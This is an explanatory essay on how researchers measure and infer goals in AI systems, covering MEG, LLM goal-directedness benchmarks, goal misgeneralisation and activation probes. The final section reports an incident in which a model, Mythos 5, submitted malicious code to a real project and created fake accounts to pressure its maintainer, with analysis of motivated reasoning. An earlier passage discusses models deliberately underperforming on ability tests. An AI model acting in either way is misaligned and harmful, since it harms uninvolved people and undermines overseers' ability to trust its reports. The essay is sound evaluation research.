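A goal predicts nothing until the observer says how well the system pursues it. MEG covers every level of success. For each average utility that some policy could earn, the observer finds the policy that earns it while being as random as possible in every other respect. "Random" here means having high entropy, which is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability of the chosen action. By taking the most random policy, the observer assumes nothing about the system except that it pursues this goal with this much success. The observer then picks whichever of these policies best predicts the actual behaviour and subtracts the score of uniform guessing:

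$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\pi'\in\Pi_U}\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t\left(\ln\pi'(a_t\mid s_t)-\ln\frac{1}{|A_t|}\right)\right]$$

Here π is the system's policy, $|A_t|$ is the number of actions available at decision *t*, and $\Pi_U$ is the set containing the most random policy or policies at each level of success under the utility function *U*. The result is a difference in log loss, so it has the same units as the maze results.

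The standard example is a mouse with a piece of cheese to its left or its right, with equal probability. The mouse can tell which side the cheese is on, and the utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. Suppose it heads for the cheese 80% of the time. When there is only one decision, the most random policies are softmax policies, so the model mouse heads for the cheese with probability

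$$\frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta}+e^{-\beta}}$$

This equals 0.8 when β = ln 2. The average log-probability that this model gives to the real mouse's moves is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. For uniform guessing it is ln ½ = −0.69. The score is therefore −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19. The same calculation for other mice gives:

| How often the mouse heads for the cheese | Score |
|---|---|
| Always | 0.69 |
| 95% | 0.49 |
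| 80% | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 20% | 0.19 |
| Never | 0.69 |

MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one. At 0.19 per trial, 50 trials with the 80% mouse would on average favour the cheese hypothesis over random movement by about 15,000 to one. The hypothesis is then almost certain, but the mouse's preference for cheese is no stronger than it was on the first trial.

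A mouse that always goes left gets the cheese half the time, so the best-fitting β and the score are both 0. After watching the mouse for a while, you could predict its every move, but assuming that its goal is to get cheese wouldn't help.

### Computing the score

With several decisions in a row, the model has to look ahead, and it has to allow for its own future randomness. It values an action by working backwards from the last decision:

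$$Q_t(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[U_t+\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\sum_{a'}e^{\beta Q_{t+1}(s',a')}\right]$$

For very large β, the second term is just the value of the best next action. For smaller positive β, it also gives some credit to states that leave several good options open, much like the bonus for varied choices in the proof by Cao and colleagues. If the observer knows which utility function to test, the algorithm is:

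1. Guess a value for β and calculate *Q* for every state and action.
2. Turn *Q* into a softmax policy and work out the average utility that this policy would earn.
3. If the real system earns more than the model, raise β. If it earns less, lower β.
4. Repeat until the two match, then compare the model's predictions with uniform guessing.

Step 3 works because the slope of the score with respect to β is the system's average utility minus the model's. The score also has only one peak, so the search can't get stuck on a lower one.

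Every system has a score of 0 at β = 0, and by the slope formula, how the score changes from there depends on the system only through its average utility. Two systems that earn the same average utility for a goal therefore get the same score for it, however differently they behave. A mouse that always finds the cheese on the left but finds it only 60% of the time on the right scores 0.19, the same as one that succeeds 80% of the time on both sides. For a known goal in this kind of environment, MEG measures performance on an unusual scale.

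Often the observer doesn't know the goal. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a content recommender that may be trying to influence a user's preferences in some unknown direction. The observer then chooses a set of candidate utility functions and takes the highest score that any of them gets. The set might consist of all utility functions of certain variables. If the only variable is whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are effectively three functions: one that favours getting it, one that favours not getting it, and one that is indifferent. For larger problems, a neural network can represent the utility function, and the algorithm adjusts the network's weights along with β. This search can stop at a local maximum, so it gives only a lower bound on the highest score.

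### Units, direction and influence

The units of a utility function are arbitrary, so a score shouldn't depend on them. In a softmax model with β fixed at 1, it would. For a mouse that always reaches the cheese, the average log-probability would be −0.13 with utilities of ±1 and −0.018 with utilities of ±2, even though the mouse's behaviour is the same. MEG searches over β, so doubling the utilities halves the best β without changing the score. MacDermott and colleagues prove that the score stays the same if one adds a constant to the utility function or multiplies it by any number except 0.

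The table is symmetrical because "any number" includes −1. A mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time gets the same score for the goal of obtaining cheese as one that heads for it 80% of the time. MacDermott and colleagues defend this because the score measures how unlikely the performance is to be an accident, and consistent failure is as unlikely as consistent success. They note that the score could instead be made negative whenever the system does worse than a random policy. That would separate the two mice, but it still wouldn't rule out a mouse that wants the cheese and has an anti-rational planner.

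A system scores 0 for a goal it can't affect. The mouse has no influence over the weather, so all its policies earn the same average utility for the goal of a sunny day. The most random of these policies is uniform guessing, which is also the baseline that the score subtracts, so the difference is 0. The highest possible score is the sum of $\ln|A_t|$ over all decisions. A system reaches this limit if it follows a unique optimal policy or a unique worst one. Longer tasks have higher limits, so scores from different tasks aren't directly comparable. One could divide each score by its limit, which would give the 80% mouse a score of 28%.

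### Means that look like ends

Suppose eating the cheese raises the mouse's chance of surviving the night from 60% to 90%, and survival is all the mouse cares about. Cheese then has utility 0.9 for the mouse, and no cheese has utility 0.6. These utilities are a rescaled version of the cheese goal, so the mouse gets the same score for cheese as for survival.

MacDermott and colleagues prove a general version of this, which they call the pseudo-terminal-goal theorem. Let *T* be what the system ultimately affects and *S* a set of intermediate variables. If *S* screens off the decisions from *T*, so that someone who knew *S* would learn nothing more about *T* from the decisions, then the system's score for *S* is at least as high as its score for *T*, provided that the candidate set includes every utility function of the variables in question. The proof converts any utility function of *T* into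 one of *S*:

$$U_S(s)=\sum_t P(T=t\mid S=s)\,U_T(t)$$

Every policy has the same average under both functions, so the nearer goal yields every prediction the observer could derive from the distant one.

This helps an observer detect goals, because a system with plans for next week must also look goal-directed about tomorrow. But the score can't separate ends from means, which makes it harder to learn what the system ultimately values.

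A system that pursues a goal can score 0 if the screening condition fails. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and someone takes an umbrella only when it rains. For the goal of being comfortable (dry when it rains, unencumbered when it doesn't), this person scores the full 0.69 per day. For any goal that concerns only whether they have an umbrella, they score 0, because they take it half the time. Having an umbrella doesn't screen off the decision from comfort, since the weather affects both the decision and comfort. If the observer adds the weather to the variables, the score returns to 0.69.

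### Walking near a cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tested the two algorithms in CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid. The walker starts in the top left corner and aims for the top right, with a cliff along the top row between them. With probability 0.3, wind pushes the walker one extra square up. The reward is 10 in the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 anywhere else.

In one experiment, they extended the goal region from one square to two, three and four, and scored an optimal policy for each size. They calculated the score for the actual reward and searched for the best-fitting utility function over squares, using a small neural network to represent it.

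| Squares in the goal region | Score for the actual reward | Score for the best-fitting utility function |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

All four policies are optimal, yet the score for the actual reward falls by about half. A larger goal region is easier to reach, so more policies do well and success is weaker evidence of deliberate pursuit. The small rise at the end goes against this trend, and MacDermott and colleagues don't explain it. The best-fitting score stays high because the optimal policy heads for the nearest goal squares and ignores the rest. A utility function that rewards only those squares is harder to score well on by accident, and the walker does just as well on it.

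The best-fitting goal is therefore narrower than the real one. An observer who took it literally would expect the walker to ignore the other goal squares if something blocked the nearest ones.

In the first row, the best-fitting score is lower than the score for the actual reward. A flexible neural network can presumably represent something close to the actual reward, so the search must have stopped before reaching the maximum. The best-fitting score in this row is therefore a lower bound that understates the true maximum.

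The other experiment scored epsilon-greedy policies with different error rates.

| Error rate ε | Score for the actual reward | Score for the best-fitting utility function |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |

Both scores fall towards 0 as the walker gets more random, as they should. But at ε = 0.1, the walker's score for the reward it is pursuing is only 2.4, less than a tenth of its score for the best-fitting function, even though it still makes the best move about nine times out of ten.

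The likely reason is that the walker's epsilon-greedy errors are equally frequent however much utility they lose, while MEG's softmax model makes errors rarer when they lose more. Take an invented system that makes ten left-or-right choices and gets each one wrong 10% of the time. A mistake loses 1 unit of utility in nine of the choices and 100 in the tenth. To account for such frequent mistakes in the tenth choice, β has to be very low, about 0.03, and at that level the model treats the other nine choices as coin tosses. The total score is 0.45. With a utility function that wrongly assigns the same loss to all ten mistakes, the softmax model can fit every choice exactly and the score is 3.68, about eight times higher. In CliffWorld, a step over the edge loses far more utility than a detour, and the neural network was free to find a utility function under which the walker's errors lost little.

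The 2.4 would therefore mislead anyone who read it as "hardly cares about the goal".

### What the score depends on

The choice of variables affects the score most. The mouse that always goes left scores 0 for the goal of getting cheese, but the full 0.69 for the goal of being on the left. If the candidate set includes path-copying goals, which reward the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore warn that it would be pointless to score a language model for the text it outputs. In MEG, the observer can avoid this problem by leaving actions out and defining utility over states alone. The researchers also mention penalising complex utility functions as an alternative, but MEG has no such penalty. The 2018 test averages over its goals with prior weights, whereas MEG uses the highest-scoring goal, so enlarging the candidate set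 can raise the MEG score but never lower it.

The opposite mistake is to leave out the variable the system cares about. The system will then score low however strongly it pursues its goal. MacDermott and colleagues recommend treating the score as the evidence a particular set of variables provides, and point out that a lack of evidence for goals doesn't show that the system has none.

To calculate the score, the observer has to know what would have happened if the system had acted differently. A log of past behaviour isn't enough for this, so in practice the observer has to be able to run other policies in the same environment. The calculation may also take too much computation in large environments. The experiments ran on a laptop, but CliffWorld has only 40 squares.

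Finally, the score reflects only the situations the system encounters. Two mice might behave identically in any given room but turn different ways at the first fork. If one then enters a maze and solves it perfectly, while the other enters an open room and wanders about, the first mouse's score may be many times the second's. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that deliberately changing the situation, or examining the system's internals, might separate real goals from ones that fit by coincidence.

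MEG also has no counterpart to the device description. It compares a goal's predictions only with uniform guessing, so a thermostat gets the maximum score for keeping the temperature near its setting, even though the reactive rule would predict its behaviour just as well. A high score therefore doesn't mean that a goal is the best explanation of the behaviour.

### Is there anything objective to measure?

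Rajcic and Søgaard argue that goal-directedness is not an objective property. Much of their argument is directed at MEG and uses variations on the mouse example, some of which are much stronger objections than others.

In one example, the mouse is in a grid with no cheese. Every strategy is equally good, so random wandering looks the same as the pursuit of cheese, and Rajcic and Søgaard say that the definition makes any agent goal-directed towards anything outside its influence. The score here is 0, since the mouse can't affect whether it gets cheese. They reply that 0 is also the highest score available, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed. That is true if the score is expressed as a share of its maximum, because 0 out of 0 has no definite value. But if the score measures evidence, it isn't paradoxical for a situation to provide none. A better objection would be that a hungry mouse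 might search an empty grid methodically, which MEG can't detect because it depends on what the mouse's moves achieve and doesn't account for what the mouse believes.

They also imagine replacing the mouse with a stone, which has no alternative actions, and accept that the theorem about influence may already cover this case.

In the next case, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse falls in whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that whether this mouse counts as goal-directed depends on how the observer formalises "affecting" the outcome. But the proof only requires that every policy earns the same average utility, so if the mouse falls in regardless, the score is 0. If the observer also records how soon the mouse falls in, its moves make a difference, and a mouse that runs straight for the hole scores above 0. The answer does depend on the formalisation, because whether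 the mouse falls in and how soon it does so are different questions.

The argument from granularity is stronger. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and it might want to eat the cheese now or claim it for later. Any goal an observer describes can be made more specific by adding a condition, and Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that there is a general way to tell which goal the mouse has. MEG can sometimes distinguish between such goals, but the one that scores higher may not be the right one. In the CliffWorld run with four goal squares, the narrower goal scored much higher than the wider one, even though it was narrower than the real goal. And if the grid only ever contains cheddar, the goals "cheese" and "cheddar" get exactly the same score.

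*The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that formal measures address the worry about interpretation by making the interpretation explicit and relative to a set of candidate goals. This makes the measurement repeatable, but it does not settle which of the candidate goals, if any, is the system's own.

The last variation adds a second mouse. Each mouse can smell the cheese and see what the other decides, and they decide simultaneously. The arrows in the causal diagram now form a cycle, so the standard way of factoring a joint probability fails. If one mouse moves away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, which depends on what the first mouse thinks the second will think. Existing methods for such games look for strategies that neither player would want to deviate from, but Rajcic and Søgaard point out that the computation required grows exponentially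 with the number of possible decisions.

Part of the difficulty goes away if the mice react to each other's previous moves, because arrows that run forward in time can't form a circle. An observer can then treat the second mouse as part of the first one's environment and calculate MEG as usual, as long as the second mouse would follow the same rule whatever the first one did. If it would learn and adapt, the observer needs to model that too. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) discusses one formal tool for several agents, causal games, which extend multi-agent influence diagrams to more demanding causal questions. Such tools provide a notation for systems that reason about one another, but they don't remove the difficulty.

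The examples show that an observer can't interpret a MEG score apart from the list of variables used to calculate it, and MacDermott and colleagues say much the same in their list of limitations. The examples don't show that MEG gives wrong answers in the cases it was built for.

### Trying and being able

A system can fail to reach a goal because it pursues the goal weakly or because it lacks the ability. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked the language model GPT-OSS-20B to move to a goal square in grids from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15. The share of best moves fell steadily as the researchers enlarged the grids and added walls. The instructions stayed the same, so weaker pursuit of the goal is an unlikely explanation. MEG can't distinguish weak pursuit from lack of ability, because for a known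 goal it depends only on performance.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two. (Everitt also worked on MEG.) They define goal-directedness as a system's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and they compare what it achieves with what it could achieve by using its abilities fully:

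$$\mathrm{GD}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{actual}}]-\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{full use}}]-\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}$$

*R* is the total reward on the task. A score of 1 means the system fully uses its abilities, and 0 means it does no better than chance. A score above 1 means the observer has underestimated those abilities.

One of their tasks is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. With four blocks whose heights are random between 5 and 10 cm, two blocks picked at random average 15 cm and the best two average 17 cm. Suppose that model A measures well enough to average 16.8 cm but actually averages 16.35. Its score is 1.35/1.8 = 0.75. Model B measures badly and could average only 16.2 cm, but it does average 16.2. It scores 1, although its towers are shorter. (The averages for A and B are made up.)

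The "full use" term is hard to estimate because nobody can observe what a model would do if it tried its best. Everitt and colleagues estimate it by testing each ability separately. In the tower task, a model can measure any block as often as it likes, and each reading has a random error of about 10% of the block's height. In a separate test, the model only has to find the height of one block, and the researchers record its error. They then simulate the tower task 10,000 times. Each time, they add errors from the separate test to the true heights, pick the two blocks that seem tallest, and record the true height of the tower those blocks would make.

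| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Build the tallest two-block tower from noisy measurements | Estimating heights |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers, with the lower one as high as possible | Listing, evaluating and choosing arrangements |
| Plan and execute | The same, but also build the towers, with random interference | The same, plus building |
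| Combined | The same, but with heights that the model has to measure | All of the above |

The interference in the third task is a 20% chance that an action turns into a random one and a 20% chance that a Wikipedia excerpt appears among the status messages. Everitt and colleagues ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, 30 times on each task and subtask with three, four and five blocks.

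Most of the models didn't use their abilities fully. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their shortfall on the two tasks that involve measuring was small enough to be due to chance. Their main failing was measuring too little. Every model took fewer readings per block when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, noted that it should probably measure them again, but didn't, and built a poor pair of towers.

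As expected, the score differed from plain performance. No model did the plan-and-execute task perfectly, but the two leading models still scored very high because they built as well in that task as in the separate building test. GPT-4 and GPT-4o built almost perfectly in the building test but did no better than the other models on the full task, so their scores were lower.

Longer conversations don't fully explain why models do worse on the full task. Everitt and colleagues tested this by having the three Gemini models do the subtasks one after another in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than on the full task, though the length did seem to hurt Gemini 1.5 Flash.

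The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Two cruder tests gave similar orders, with exceptions among the Gemini models. One counted how many times a model measured a single block before stopping, and the other checked whether it would rebuild a tower that kept falling. Everitt and colleagues take this as a sign that goal-directedness is a fairly stable trait of a model. Eight models in one toy world of blocks are a narrow basis for that conclusion, and the researchers say they would want hundreds of tasks in tens of domains.

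The researchers also tried to change Gemini 2.0 Flash's effort through prompts. Telling it to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, especially with five blocks. Even with encouragement, the model did much worse than it could have by fully using its abilities. This is a little hard to reconcile with its near-perfect average score on the same task.

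*GDM paper*, a short forum comment on the study, interprets the same results in the opposite way. It puts the two leading models above 95% and GPT-4 above 70%, and concludes that the test is mostly saturated. If so, the test can't show whether later, much stronger models are more goal-directed than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The comment also points out that the method works only for tasks that divide cleanly into parts, where performance on the parts predicts performance on the whole.

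The estimate of ability also assumes that a small task needs less motivation than a large one. If a model holds back in the separate tests as well, the observer will underestimate what it can do and its score will be too high. A model that deliberately did badly everywhere could look fully committed. Everitt and colleagues argue that the assumption holds in their data, because otherwise the models would have shown no shortfall beyond the effect of conversation length. That rules out the models holding back equally on large and small tasks, but they may still have held back somewhat on the small ones.

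These scores measure how strongly a model pursues the goal in the prompt. But developers also train models to keep their answers short and finish promptly. A model that strongly pursued those aims would stop measuring early, and its low score on the towers would reflect its pursuit of them.

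## Testing an inferred goal by changing the situation or looking inside the system

CoinRun is a platform game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles and enemies to collect a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right end. When they put the coin in random places, the agent still got past the obstacles but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. They call this failure goal misgeneralisation, in which a system in a new situation keeps its abilities but uses them for something other than the goal its training rewarded.

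On the training levels, the same moves are best for "collect the coin" and "reach the end of the level". Both goals therefore have the same log loss, and observing more levels of this kind would not change the prior odds between them. In the corridor example, a best move has probability 0.9 and each other move 1/30. At that error rate, a single move that is best for only one of the goals shifts the odds towards that goal by a factor of 27.

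Knowing the training reward doesn't solve the problem. The researchers knew that the reward in CoinRun came only from the coin, but that was a poor guide to what the agent would do once the coin had moved. More varied training helped, and the agent missed the coin less often when they placed it at random on a small share of the training levels.

Running past the coin is strong evidence that the coin isn't the goal, but it doesn't rule out a device description such as "run right and jump over whatever is in the way". A level laid out in reverse could distinguish that rule from the goal of reaching the end. The table shows which way the character would run under each hypothesis at the start of three invented levels.

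| Level | Goal: the coin | Goal: the end of the level | Rule: run right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin and end on the right, as in training | Right | Right | Right |
| Coin behind the starting point, end on the right | Left | Right | Right |
| Coin and end on the left | Left | Left | Right |

The reversed level would be harder to interpret, because no level in training ended on the left. If the agent ran right and got stuck, it might be following the rule, or it might be trying to reach the end but failing to recognise where the end was.

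### Choosing the situations

In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) worked out how much an observer could learn by designing the agent's environments. Suppose the observer wants to know how much the triangle values the blue balloon, on a scale where getting nothing is worth 0 and the magenta balloon is worth 1. The observer builds a maze that offers a choice between the blue balloon for certain and a 50% chance of the magenta one. If the triangle takes the gamble, blue is worth less than 0.5, and the next maze offers a 25% chance. Each choice halves the remaining range, so seven choices narrow it to a width of less than 0.01.

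The same method works for many outcomes at once. One artificial environment can contain a separate gamble for each state, and an observer who sees the whole policy learns the agent's choice in every gamble. Amin and Singh prove that a logarithmic number of experiments recovers everything about the reward except its zero point and unit, which is as much as is theoretically possible. If the observer has to pick from a fixed list of environments, the simple strategy of always running the experiment that would add the most information is close to the best.

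These results depend on strong assumptions. Arghal and colleagues list full observability, optimal pursuit of the goal, perfect generalisation to new environments, and an observer who can design environments and run the system in them. They think these assumptions are unlikely to all hold for agents built on language models.

Mistakes alone can make the search fail. If the triangle makes the wrong choice 10% of the time, the chance that all seven choices are right is only 48%. Repeating each choice five times and going with the majority raises this to 94%. But both figures assume a constant error rate, and the search moves towards gambles that the triangle values about the same as the blue balloon. Under softmax, the last few choices would be nearly random.

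Generalisation is harder to check. The theory assumes that one reward function governs the system's choices in every environment, but a trained network may not have such a function. It might run to the end of levels that resemble its training and do something unrelated elsewhere. The halving search would still return a number, because it never offers the same choice twice and so can't uncover a contradiction. It would therefore be sensible to hold back some experiments to check the fitted reward's predictions.

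### Changing what actions do

An observer can also keep the objects where they are and change the effects of the system's actions. In *Discovering when an agent is present in a system*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) use this idea to define an agent as a system whose policy would change if its actions had different effects.

Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares that goes left or right to look for cheese. The floor is icy, so it may slip and end up on the opposite side. Suppose the cheese is on the right 80% of the time, the mouse slips 10% of the time, and it can't tell where the cheese is. Going right then gets the cheese with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. If the floor becomes so icy that the mouse slips 90% of the time, going right succeeds only 26% of the time and going left succeeds 74% of the time. By the definition, a mouse that learns this and switches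 to going left is an agent, and one that keeps going right out of habit is not, even though both would have behaved the same way on the original floor.

Kenton and colleagues find out what the mouse is adapting for by drawing a causal graph with variables for the mouse's move, its new position and whether it gets the cheese. Each has a mechanism variable that represents the rule behind it. These are, respectively, the mouse's policy, the iciness of the floor and the distribution of the cheese. The observer changes one mechanism at a time, holds the others fixed, and checks whether the policy responds.

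The observer then checks which responses remain when a link in the graph is cut. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, the mouse has no reason to adapt to the ice, so its response to the ice depends on something downstream of its position. Nothing in the graph is downstream of the cheese, so the method labels the cheese as the utility and the move as a decision. This separates ends from means, which maximum entropy goal-directedness can't do, but the result depends on the chosen graph. If the observer added the mouse's survival as a consequence of eating, the cheese might turn out to be a means.

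Dennett treated the thermostat as a borderline case. Kenton and colleagues classify it differently depending on whether they include the process that created it. Suppose a room is at 16 degrees, the thermostat is set to 20, and someone has modified the heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat switches the heater on, the room gets colder, and the thermostat leaves it on. Its policy hasn't adapted, so the thermostat alone isn't an agent by their definition. But if its designers had known about the modified heater, they would probably have built a different thermostat. The thermostat and its creation process together adapt, so the combined system is an agent.

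They apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning. A network that has stopped learning won't generally adapt if its actions start to have different effects, but training with those effects would have produced a different network. So the training process counts as an agent and the finished network generally doesn't.

One objection is that people normally use "agent" for a physical thing that exists at a particular time, so it is odd to apply the word to a thermostat plus the people who designed it years ago. The wider boundary would also include many other systems. For example, a spinal reflex together with evolution would pass the test, because humans would have different reflexes if they had evolved in a different world.

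The coin game shows a more practical problem for inferring goals. If the researchers had changed which moves led to the coin during training, the finished network would have been different, so the wider boundary, which includes training, gives the coin as the goal. But the network itself ran past the coin. Predicting the network's behaviour requires drawing the boundary around the network alone, and there the definition generally finds no agent.

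The definition also depends on cleanly separating slow changes to the rules from single events. A person who hears that the floor is now slippery can change their policy at once. A language model with frozen weights may do the same if its prompt describes the new rules, so whether a frozen network adapts depends partly on what it can learn from its inputs. Outside a toy example, the observer may be unable to alter each rule separately, or even to agree with others on what the variables are, which would make the definition mainly a thought experiment.

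### Reading beliefs and goals from activations

An observer can also use a neural network's activations as evidence. These are the numbers its internal units produce as it processes an input. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some fact from those numbers.

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, used classifiers to look for goal-directedness itself. According to Rajcic and Søgaard, the method trains classifiers on activations from models with sparse and with dense training objectives, and treats sparsity as a sign of goal-directedness. A reward for reaching one balloon is sparse, while a reward for every step along a fixed path is dense. The assumption is plausible because reaching a distant reward takes planning, while following a path that rewards every step takes hardly any. But such a classifier learns to distinguish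 kinds of training, so it might correctly label the CoinRun agent, whose reward was sparse, as goal-directed without showing whether the agent was heading for the coin or the end of the level.

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that goals leave a recognisable trace inside networks. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two artificial classification tasks, and then trained probes to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The probes did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goals aren't directly encoded, because different networks can implement the same goal in different ways.

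That conclusion goes further than the experiment supports. The probes had to find a pattern common to many separately trained networks, whereas a probe for a single network only has to work for that network. They also read raw weights rather than activations, and sorting points into two classes is a weak example of a goal. Rajcic and Søgaard's conceptual objection is more persuasive. A mouse might find cheese by searching for something yellow, without representing cheese internally. It reaches cheese because the yellow things in its surroundings are cheese, so an observer who looked only inside the mouse would miss part of the explanation.

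Arghal and colleagues used both kinds of evidence in their 2026 study of GPT-OSS-20B. They used ten random grids for each of five sizes and six wall densities, with ten runs per grid. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, did not significantly change performance, so the model wasn't relying on a habit such as heading for one corner.

They also added a key to the grid. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards it. About 97% of its moves were right, so those detours made up only about one move in fifty. A third layout had two equally short paths with a useless key on one of them, and the model collected the key in 67% of runs. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates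 keys with progress in games and doesn't always suppress that association in favour of the goal in the prompt. An observer who had only seen grids with locked doors could not have told whether the model valued keys or fetched them only to open the door.

To look inside the model, the researchers trained probes to predict whether each cell of the grid held the model, the goal, a wall or open space. Together, the predictions form a map of the grid as the model appears to represent it. A probe with one hidden layer got about 70% of cells right, and its top predictions for the positions of the model and the goal were less than two steps off on average, even on the largest grids. On 11 by 11 grids, a linear probe got 39% of cells right, compared with 76% for the probe with a hidden layer.

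A map like this could help separate goals from beliefs. If the model makes a move that is wrong on the real grid but right on the decoded map, it may be pursuing the goal with a false belief about where things are.

| Grid size | Moves that were best on the real grid | Moves that were best on the decoded map | Share of wrong moves that were best on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
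| 9 × 9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 42.4% |
| 11 × 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 13 × 13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
| 15 × 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |

Arghal and colleagues conclude that a substantial share of the failures came from inaccurate representations of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. The last column supports this, but the middle two weaken it. On the 15 by 15 grids, about 21% of moves were wrong on the real grid, and roughly 13% of all moves were wrong there but right on the decoded map. Yet the decoded map fits the model's moves no better overall than the real grid does, so about as many moves must be right on the real grid and wrong on the map. Some of the map's errors probably come from the probe rather than the model. Moving the decoded positions at random and counting how many wrong moves still came out right would show how much of the last column is due to chance.

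They also tried to decode the model's next ten moves. The best decoder predicted the next move correctly 66% of the time from activations recorded after the model had reasoned, compared with 42% from those recorded before. The best result for predicting all of the first five moves correctly was 7.3%, from activations recorded before reasoning. That is far above the 0.1% expected from guessing each move separately, but paths often continue in one direction. If one path in five started with five identical moves, picking a direction at random and repeating it would be right 5% of the time.

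Even a perfect probe would show only that information is present, and the model might not use it. To test whether it does, Arghal and colleagues replaced activations with ones from grids where the model or the goal was somewhere else. Replacing them in a single layer, at the text positions the probes had read, had no effect. The model's moves changed only when they replaced the activations in every layer at once, either where the grid appeared in the text or just before the model's answer.

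The probe was trained to find the square that the prompt marks as the goal. A model told to avoid that square would also have to represent its location, and the same probe might find it just as easily. The probe therefore decodes something closer to a belief about where the square is than a desire to reach it. The evidence that the model is trying to reach the square still comes from its moves.

### Replaying an incident with different facts

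In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested the cybersecurity skills of Mythos 5, an Anthropic language model, by having it retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. AISI (2026) reports in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that, in the most severe case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model, which had internet access and lacked the safeguards of Anthropic's general-release models, took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs.

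During the incident, the model referred to the people it was attacking as "personas", so its conduct fits two very different goals. It might aim to avoid harming real people but have mistaken the maintainer for part of the exercise, or it might pursue the task with little regard for whether the maintainer was real.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tried to distinguish between these explanations by replaying the incident with different facts. They condensed the run, up to just before the model submitted the code, into a summary like those that software for long tasks often produces. They replaced misleading words such as "persona" and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. The model then continued for up to 50 turns, with a simulator producing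 the responses so that nothing reached the internet. Separately, they asked the model directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

With about four additions, the model started to answer more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but its conduct didn't change. With all 16 additions, it continued the attack in 25 of 25 runs, counting preparations as well as attempts. When the researchers also added a section with an instruction not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25.

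This rules out the most charitable explanation, that the model would have stopped if its notes had said the maintainer was real. Even if that explanation allowed for an attack in half of such runs, the chance of seeing one in all 25 would be about 1 in 34 million.

A weaker version of it is still possible. The model may have read the added facts and still concluded that the maintainer was simulated, as its reasoning sometimes did even after explicit corrections. Its answers to direct questions don't establish what it believed while working on the task, just as the probabilities the medical models reported may not have been the ones they acted on. The replays were in fact simulated, so this conclusion would have been correct there, even if the model reached it through bad reasoning.

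Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 engaged in a form of motivated reasoning, probably in favour of completing its task. They identified 15 types of clearly invalid argument in the models' answers about whether the maintainer was real. For example, Mythos 5 often took signs that the maintainer used AI coding tools as evidence of a planted target, although many human developers use them too. Every invalid argument supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. This is weaker evidence of motivated reasoning than it may seem, because the maintainer was real and bad arguments will tend to support the wrong answer. Stronger evidence is that Mythos 5 gave more of these arguments than less capable Anthropic models, which makes a lack of ability an unlikely explanation.

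If this diagnosis is right, the model's goal is influencing its belief, which is a problem for utility-fitting because it treats goals and beliefs as separate inputs to a decision. An observer who took the stated belief at face value would then infer a more considerate goal than the model's conduct supports.

The replays are consistent with the model having a strong tendency to finish the task. They are also consistent with it giving some weight to explicit instructions, since it stopped in 22 of 25 runs when its notes told it not to attack. They don't suggest that it was trying to harm the maintainer as an end in itself, because the attack was a means of completing the task. A replay that offered an equally effective but harmless route would test this more directly.

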